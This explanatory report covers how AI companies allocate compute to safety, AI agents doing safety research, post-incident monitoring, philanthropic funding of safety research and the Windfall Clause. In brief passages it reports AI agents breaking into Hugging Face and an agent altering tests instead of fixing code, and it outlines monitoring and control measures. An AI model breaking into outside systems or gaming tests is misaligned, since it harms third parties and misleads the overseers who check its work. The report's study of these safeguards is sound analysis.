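Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. On 1 August 2024, Altman restated the promise, writing that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company" (Windows Central, *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*).

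This promise differed from the one made the previous July, although Altman presented them as the same. It was no longer tied to the 2023 stock of compute or the four-year period, so it appeared to cover much more compute. It also replaced research on superintelligence with "safety efforts", which could include testing a product before release or filtering what users type. OpenAI could therefore meet the new target without giving any extra chips to the research it had first promised to support.

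### How a fixed amount shrinks

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. If total compute multiplies by g each year, a fifth of the 2023 stock makes up this share after t years:

share = 20% ÷ gᵗ

If compute triples every year, it multiplies by 27 in three years, and the share falls to about 0.7%. The world's AI computing capacity has grown slightly faster than that, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to the Croatian magazine Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. The table applies both rates to the promise. The last column assumes that OpenAI meant 5% a year.

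| Years after July 2023 | 20% of the 2023 stock, if compute triples | 20% of the 2023 stock, at 3.3 times a year | 5% of the 2023 stock, at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Even if the promised compute had been delivered in full, it would therefore have been well under 1% of the total by July 2026. For OpenAI, the true share would probably be lower than the table shows, because the company has grown faster than the world average. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier.

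But growth in OpenAI's compute does not explain the team's shortage. At these growth rates, a fifth of the 2023 stock would still have been 7% to 8% of the company's compute when it disbanded the team, several times the 1% to 2% that daily.dev reports.

A promise of 20% of current compute would be much more expensive to keep. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the safety allocation would have to grow 36-fold in three years, and safety researchers might not find good uses for it that quickly. A fixed share of current compute is still easier for outsiders to interpret, because they don't need to know how much compute the company owned on a particular day in 2023.

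### Where a developer's compute goes

An AI developer uses compute to run finished models for customers (called inference), to run experiments, to train the final version of each model and to study safety. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a large one. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and training, and that less than half of that $5 billion went to final training runs of released models.

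Epoch AI estimates the compute a developer uses rather than the chips it owns, because several developers rent much of their capacity (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus allows a more direct estimate for that company. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* by Tom's Hardware, which had to estimate the figures for the last two uses.

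| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025, $ billion | First half of 2026, $ billion | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most 0.12 | At most 0.64 | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | At least 66% |
| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 | 100% |

Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Because compute was scarce, a safety team inside the company competed for it with paying customers and the researchers building the next model.

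Anthropic did not state in its prospectus how much it spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It told investors that safety work competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people, and that the returns on safety work are unclear.

On 17 September 2026, however, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the same share applied to the whole $5.93 billion in the table, safety work would have used about $360 million of compute in six months, or 4% of Anthropic's total. That is almost three times the $130 million in grants for AI resilience that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising in June. The estimate is rough, because "internal use"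 may include work that Anthropic does not count as research and development.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which news outlets interpret in different ways. Most accounts, including Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), say that 12% of the compute AI agents used for research and development went to safety projects. If so, safety's share of the remaining research compute must have been below 6%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets the 12% as the agents' share of all research compute, in which case it would not measure safety work.

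A single week is also a small sample. One large training run would push the safety share down for as long as it lasted, and a quiet week would push it up. Anthropic presents the measurement as a snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down. Regular publication would show whether safety's share was rising or falling.

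### What counts as safety compute

Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and evaluations. It called its estimates conservative and noted that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. A team could double its useful output by hiring more researchers while barely changing its share of compute.

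Many training runs serve both safety and capability. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers and easier to control, and the same run might teach it to refuse dangerous requests. An accountant could assign all, some or none of that compute to safety.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for research and training, including 50 for pure safety research and 100 for a run that makes its model both safer and more useful. Safety's share is 5% if the company leaves out the mixed run, 10% if it counts half, and 15% if it counts all of it. The company could therefore triple its reported share by changing only how it counts that run.

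It is similarly unclear whether safeguards on finished products should count toward a company's safety share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a disclosure in which 4% of a company's compute goes to research other than capabilities research and another 4% to classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse. Counting the classifiers would double the company's safety share, but they protect users of existing models, and researchers may learn nothing from them about the next model.

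In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek to define capabilities work so that companies can limit it. They accept that no definition will be exact, and would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capabilities work than let companies relabel capabilities work as something else. They also ignore activities that use little compute, since these hardly affect the total.

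A safety pledge could follow the same rule and exclude every mixed run. This would understate safety work, particularly at companies that build safety into their main training. But it would be harder to manipulate, and a company that wanted credit for a mixed run could explain separately what the run achieved.

Even a clear definition is useful only if companies report honestly. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no other chips in use. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which could allow the first check.

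### Research by AI agents

More compute lets a safety team run more experiments. Since 2026, it has also been able to replace some of the researchers' own work, because AI agents can propose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

Anthropic demonstrated this in April 2026 with a problem similar to one that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. In December 2023, that team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If the strong model learns only from the weak model's imperfect answers, it may perform worse than it could. Researchers measure how much of the difference a training method recovers:

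gap recovered = (score with weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's full score − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the strong model can reach 80, a method that brings the strong model to 70 has recovered half of the gap.

Anthropic gave the problem to nine Claude agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings in a forum. They recovered 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. In the example above, the researchers would have reached a score of about 65 and the agents more than 79.

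The comparison favours the agents in one respect, since they worked 800 hours in total, while two people working normal hours for a week put in only about 80. But it is easy to run more agents. The 800 hours cost about $22.50 each, or $18,000 in total, and took less than four days if all nine agents worked continuously. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, $18,000 buys about 3,400 chip-hours, which the leased chips provide in roughly 40 seconds. The $360 million estimated above would pay for about 20,000 projects of this size in half a year.

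Compute is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on this kind of research, because suitable problems are scarcer. In Anthropic's demonstration, people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and see immediately which ones raised the score. Most safety questions have no such score. For example, nobody can yet measure precisely whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never encountered.

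Agents that work towards a score may also find ways to raise it without solving the problem. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to make a program pass its tests but changes the tests instead of the program. A safety method with a misleadingly good score could be worse than none, because developers might rely on it.

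The demonstration's findings also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, according to Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog summarising Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A larger compute budget would help most with this problem. A team can test an idea on small models for a few thousand dollars, but to find out whether it works on a commercial model, it has to train or retrain a model of that size. Kahn's source similarly said that the Superalignment team could publish research with the chips it had but could not pursue its more ambitious ideas.

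Cheap research agents can be used to make models more capable as well as safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If most outlets have read Anthropic's 12% figure correctly, 88% of the compute its research agents used in that July week went to work other than safety.

### Safeguards after the 2026 incidents

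OpenAI moved compute and engineers to security after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that meeting the stricter security requirements took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment projects to the newly secured systems first, which temporarily gave them priority over other research.

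OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

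OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. The figure is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023, and Xataka warns against reading it as a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Monitoring would add 5% to a company's total compute if the monitored work used a quarter of that total, and 1% if it used a twentieth.

Unlike a fixed stock of chips, spending on monitoring keeps pace with the company's growth, because each additional hour of monitored work adds its own monitoring cost. Monitoring's share of total spending can still fall if the company makes it cheaper or applies it to fewer models. Monitoring can stop a model that is misbehaving today, but unlike research, it does not by itself teach anyone how to build a model that behaves better.

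Anthropic's figures show that such a system can need little human labour. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, and its monitor had blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

Pausing work at an AI company can affect more compute than safety research uses. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, two weeks of compute for training, research and internal use cost about $456 million. Pausing a tenth of that work for two weeks would affect about $46 million of compute, while safety research would use roughly $27 million if it received 6% of the total. The company would not lose all of the $46 million, since it could use the chips to serve customers during the pause.

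OpenAI has made some of these changes part of its normal process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, describes training its most advanced models without live internet access and using its strongest models to look for ways out of their own restrictions. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases, and it had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These are the company's own descriptions, and they do not show how much compute or how many people it moved.

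### Showpiece mathematics

In October 2026, between the July break-in and that post, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

The manuscripts are a public good because any mathematician, including those who work for competitors, can read and build on them. They also bring OpenAI prestige, since solving problems that have defeated experts is impressive advertising for a model. Far more people will hear about the number of manuscripts than will read one.

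Whether the papers are a prestige project depends on whether OpenAI could have provided the same benefit more cheaply. If the aim was to advance mathematics, OpenAI could have let mathematicians use the model on the questions they considered most important. That might have produced fewer but more useful papers. But it would have meant giving outsiders access to a powerful model when OpenAI was restricting such models for safety reasons. Publishing the results shares some of the benefit without that risk.

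The compute for the 722 manuscripts was probably a small part of OpenAI's budget. If each had cost $18,000, as Anthropic's safety demonstration did, the total would have been about $13 million. Anthropic's leased chips could supply that much compute in less than eight hours. Training the model would have cost far more, but OpenAI presumably wanted the model for other purposes too. NASA, by contrast, built most of Apollo's equipment specifically for the Moon.

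The larger burden may fall on mathematicians. If an expert needed 20 hours to assess each manuscript, the whole set would take more than 14,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Lean reduces this work by confirming that a proof follows from its stated assumptions, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result is interesting.

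OpenAI could use the same kind of model for safety research, and $13 million would pay for more than 700 projects like Anthropic's. The results would be much harder to verify than a proof checked in Lean, because no program can check a claim that a model will remain honest. Safety researchers would have to judge most of the work themselves.

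## Money for independent safety research

Researchers outside the AI companies depend mainly on grants, and most of that money comes from a few donors who made their fortunes in technology. Several of these donors have also invested in the companies the researchers study.

### The size of the field

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete public figures on grants. Manifund runs a website for public grant proposals and makes some grants itself. It compiled the figures from grant databases, job advertisements, funders' posts and private messages, and describes many of the figures as best guesses.

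| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | 9 |
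| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

The total more than triples in a year, but $1.85 billion is probably more than researchers will spend in 2026. Some of the largest grants cover two or three years, and some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient funds a group that passes it on to individuals. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November, and Longview's $200 million is a target from a recruitment page it has since removed. However, the table leaves out government programmes and most universities' own spending.

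Staff numbers are less certain. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time workers, based on staff estimates from each listed organisation's website. About 1,000 of them worked outside Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, roughly half in technical research and half in policy, governance and advocacy. The count missed many academics and listed one organisation twice. Even so, the whole field was probably much smaller than Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees a year later.

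AI companies don't publish what they spend on making models more capable. The closest figure is for Anthropic, which spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the $1.85 billion would cover less than two months of one company's compute. A few per cent of that compute goes to safety, but the figure excludes salaries and every other developer, so the industry spends far more on capabilities than this comparison suggests.

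### The FTX Future Fund

The field has suddenly lost a large funder once before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It moved this quickly partly by giving budgets to more than 100 outside people, who made most of the grants.

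In November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not repay them, because Bankman-Fried had used their money to support his trading firm. The Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other funding.

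Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. US law lets the managers of a bankrupt company recover gifts it made while insolvent, normally for up to two years before the filing, because the company received nothing of similar value in return. This applies even if the recipient knew nothing of the fraud. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy managers also demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that had received $6.5 million.

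FTX's most valuable contribution to AI was the $500 million it invested in Anthropic in 2022 for about 8% of the company. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors. If they had kept the shares and later share issues had halved the stake, it would have been worth about $60 billion when Anthropic listed.

Anthropic's employees are a safer source of money in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer for its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. But grantees would still lose any future grants they were counting on. An organisation with six months of savings would face the same decisions about staff whether its donor had committed fraud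 or just become much poorer.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is now even more dominant than FTX was. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's higher figure for 2025, $409 million, is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

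Much of the increase comes from a few large grants. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four.

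Coefficient also makes decisions faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after its first conversation with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Speed is valuable if powerful AI arrives within a few years, but it leaves fewer chances to catch mistakes, which matter more when grants are larger.

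Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. According to KSL, a spokesperson told The New York Times that he and his wife moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit's name is not public, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares, whether any have been sold, or what the proceeds will pay for. Even without personal gain, the couple still have an incentive to see the shares rise if the proceeds pay for causes they support.

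In October 2026, Coefficient announced that by default it would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, according to Manifund. The equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Giving away the equity weakens the link between its AI policy work and the companies' share prices but does not remove it. Coefficient is a major funder of global health, so a large gain for the malaria charity could free some of its own money for other uses.

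### The $37 billion estimate

Coefficient's lead may not last, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have far larger fortunes to give away. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, built her estimate of at least $37 billion a year in intended giving from three pools of money:

| Source | Assumption | Assets, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | 220 |
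| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | 90 |
| Anthropic's employees | An earlier estimate of $20–40 billion, raised to reflect the company's higher value | 60 |
| Total | | 370 |

She then assumes that donors would like to spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. She considers 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. For her upper figure of about $100 billion, she assumes that both companies double in value and donors spend 15%, which comes to $111 billion.

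Anthropic's listing roughly confirmed Ransohoff's figures for the assets. At the offer price, the founders' pledges were worth about $112 billion, and employees' donations, including the company match, were worth about $66 billion. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a figure of about $40 billion a year from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, but he was using Ransohoff's model, so his figure is not an independent estimate.

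The payout rate is much more doubtful. Nick Allardice, head of the charity GiveDirectly, pointed out that very rich people usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* put the usual rate at 1% to 1.5%, even in earlier periods when the rich faced public pressure to give. At 1.2%, the $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year.

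That rate may be too low for this group. It is based on fortunes whose owners had mostly not promised to give anything, while the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion already belongs to a charity. But in 2026 the Foundation approved grants worth less than 1% of its assets, and the Anthropic founders' pledges have no deadline, so total giving is likely to be well below $37 billion for the next few years.

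Safety research would receive only part of the money donors give. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) narrows the total by considering how much of their wealth donors can turn into cash, how much they pay out and how much goes to AI safety. If, for illustration, a tenth of the payouts went to safety, the field would gain $3.7 billion a year at Ransohoff's payout rate and $440 million at Allardice's. The funders in Manifund's table expected to give half the first amount in 2026, which is more than four times the second.

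### How much can researchers use?

More money helps only if funders can find good projects and researchers can carry them out. Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its recruitment post, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but the estimate is consistent with Coefficient's present workload, since $1 billion a year is about $23 million for each of its 43 grantmaking staff on AI teams.

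Giving away an extra $3.7 billion a year would therefore take about 120 new grantmakers if each handled $30 million, or 37 if each handled $100 million. Manifund counts only 140 people working on AI safety, including support staff, across all the funders in its table.

Funders have already struggled with the growth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and now Moskovitz, recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its expected range. The chief executive of the company that runs it admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that the company had not forwarded some grants its own evaluators recommended. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had promised decisions in summer 2026 on two calls for safety research but had announced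 none by November. The head of its safety programme had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor.

His move also shows why higher salaries at one funder or laboratory may not enlarge the field. They can attract people from outside AI safety, but they can also draw experienced people from other organizations in the field. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain had found it hard to keep staff.

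Experienced researchers are harder to add than beginners, who need supervision and may take years to become supervisors themselves. If one senior researcher can supervise five juniors, 500 more juniors need 100 more supervisors. New organisations also need managers. Coefficient is trying to recruit founders through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. It especially wants people who now work at AI companies. They would bring experience to independent research, but hiring them from the companies' safety teams would weaken those teams.

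Small grants attract many applicants. A new fund run with Manifund received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects in July 2026. The reviewers may have had good reasons to reject most of the others, but more money might let some promising beginners gain experience. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made nearly 1,300 grants by November, averaging about $7,200.

Buying compute is the easiest way to turn a lot of money into research quickly. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, $100 million buys about 19 million chip-hours, which Anthropic's leased chips provide in two and a half days. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and Nvidia has promised compute worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. If AI agents can do more of the research, compute may replace some junior staff, but people still have to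 choose the problems and judge the answers. Researchers also can't buy access to the inner workings of the most advanced models, which companies may keep private.

These limits affect when donors should give. If an organisation receives $1 million this year and expects $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 adds 10% to its budget now but only 1% next year. The early money can pay for hiring and training the people who will use the later money, so donors who wait for the field to grow before giving may prevent that growth.

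### Who has a stake in the companies?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two nonprofits to investigate: Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's $36m grant came from Coefficient, not OpenAI. Berger defended this arrangement to Smith by saying that government moves slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

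But Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. A funder's financial interest in one company can encourage researchers to be lenient towards it or harsh towards its rivals. There is no evidence that either happened here.

Shared interests of this kind are common among the field's funders. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic. Some of them may have sold their shares since. Funders backed by these four investors expected to give about $1.2 billion in 2026, almost two-thirds of the total in Manifund's table. Including the OpenAI Foundation raises the share to over three-quarters.

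TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the need for checks became clearer. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, but if the shares fell because AI progress had slowed, the field would need less money too. Coefficient's wealth also still comes mainly from Facebook shares rather than Anthropic's, though Facebook's owner, Meta, is itself an AI developer.

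Donors may have more influence over which research takes place than over individual findings. They can fund safety methods that companies are happy to adopt, and leave out groups that want to stop AI development, without asking anyone to change a result. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's journalists have a conflict of interest too when they cover this subject.

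Tallinn's record shows that a donor can hold shares in an AI company and still pay for work that would restrain it. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. But researchers who depend on such a donor have to trust that he won't change his mind.

### Evidence from drugs and tobacco

Nobody has yet measured how funding affects research on AI safety, but medical researchers have studied its effect in their own field for decades. A 2017 review by the research network Cochrane combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry funding. Industry-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. They were no worse on most standard quality measures, and they more often kept patients and doctors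 from knowing who received which treatment. The bias therefore probably came from choices that those measures don't cover, such as which drug to use for comparison or which results to publish.

The effect was much stronger for tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The industry may have chosen authors who already held this view, but the public would have been misled either way.

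In both cases, companies pay for research on their own products, often with control over the design or data. Money from an Anthropic employee is less direct, and it may reach the researcher through an independent grantmaker. This should weaken the effect. But drug trials follow established methods, while people who evaluate AI models have much more freedom to choose the tests and interpret the results, which makes it easier for bias to affect their findings.

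### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The simplest way for a safety group to protect its independence is to refuse money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and all their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, and three other safety groups had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff.

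Refusing gifts from AI company employees becomes expensive if most new donors work in AI, and such a policy is hard to enforce. An employee's gift may pass through a donor-advised fund and then a pooled fund before it reaches a research group, so the group might not know who gave it. METR's rule also allows gifts from many ordinary employees, whose shares could still lose value after a critical report.

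Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups best placed to review the company. A group that is given shares can meet the requirement by selling them immediately, but it may still hope for another gift next year. Long grants with no conditions reduce the pressure to please donors, though it returns as the grants run out.

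Registering a study, which means publishing its plan before it begins, limits researchers' freedom to choose convenient results. Large, publicly funded US heart trials offer some evidence of this. Before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop. An AI evaluator could register its tests in the same way, but could not plan the investigation of an unexpected accident in advance.

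Pooled funds prevent any one donor from choosing the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. An older example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. It has an independent board and has received roughly equal funding from the US government and vehicle manufacturers since 1980. In 2000 it confirmed the link between fine particles and early death, a result that many manufacturers would not have wanted.

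This model needs a government willing to pay its half. A new US programme for university research on AI interpretability and control offers awards of about $1.5 million, roughly a hundredth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The model also doesn't guarantee researchers access to AI companies. OpenAI chose to invite investigators into its offices after the Hugging Face attack, and researchers who could lose that kind of access have a reason to be cautious, whoever pays their salaries.

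## Proposals that fix the allocation in advance

Independent safety researchers depend on donors who choose their causes after becoming rich and can change their minds. An alternative is to settle who gets the money before anyone knows which company will earn it. The most detailed plan is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any enormous future profit. Another approach, proposed in 2026 by several politicians and OpenAI's chief executive, is for the public to own part of the companies.

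### Origins of the Windfall Clause

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should develop AI far more intelligent than humans only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He called this the common good principle and thought companies could still make money under it. Shareholders would keep all profit up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and anything above it would go to humanity as a whole.

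Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford liked the idea but did little with it, because they weren't sure that directors could legally commit so much of their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe, an intern there in 2018, later examined that question, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause*. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into an outline for a binding contract. They use "windfall" more narrowly than usual, to mean a yearly profit of at least about 1% of the world's economic output, and they found no company in history that had earned that much. OpenAI helped fund their work.

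The plan relies on companies signing while a windfall still looks unlikely, because the promise then costs them little. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. They value that obligation at about $650 million in 2019. The standard present-value formula with a 10% discount rate gives $1.1 billion, but either sum is small for a large company. For comparison, the drugmaker Gilead Sciences gave away $447 million in 2015.

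In return, the company would gain goodwill from customers, recruit idealistic staff more easily and reduce the risk that a government would seize its profits. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

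Signing has since become much more expensive for the leading companies. If a company now has a 10% chance of owing $171 billion a year from 2036, the promise would cost it about $72 billion today at the same discount rate. That is slightly more than the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth at the offer price. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the cost to rise and described their project as time-sensitive.

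### What a company earning $2 trillion would owe

The contract would work like an income tax with rising rates, except that the bands are defined as shares of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration. The table applies them to a profit of $2 trillion, assuming world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band, $ billion | Owed, $ billion |
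|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 120 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 1,080 | 10.8 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 800 | 160 |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 170.8 |

On a profit of $2 trillion, the company would give away about $171 billion, or 8.5%. Under Bostrom's version, it would give away all profit above a ceiling of $1 trillion, which comes to $1 trillion. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it would owe up to $420 billion on the same profit.

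The sum falls quickly if the assumptions change. If AI doubled world output to $240 trillion, a profit of $2 trillion would stay below the 1% threshold and the company would owe only $17.6 billion. At today's output, two companies earning $1 trillion each would also owe $17.6 billion in total, and an industry of ten such companies would earn $10 trillion a year and give away $88 billion. The schedule therefore collects a lot only if one company's profits far outgrow both its rivals' profits and the world economy.

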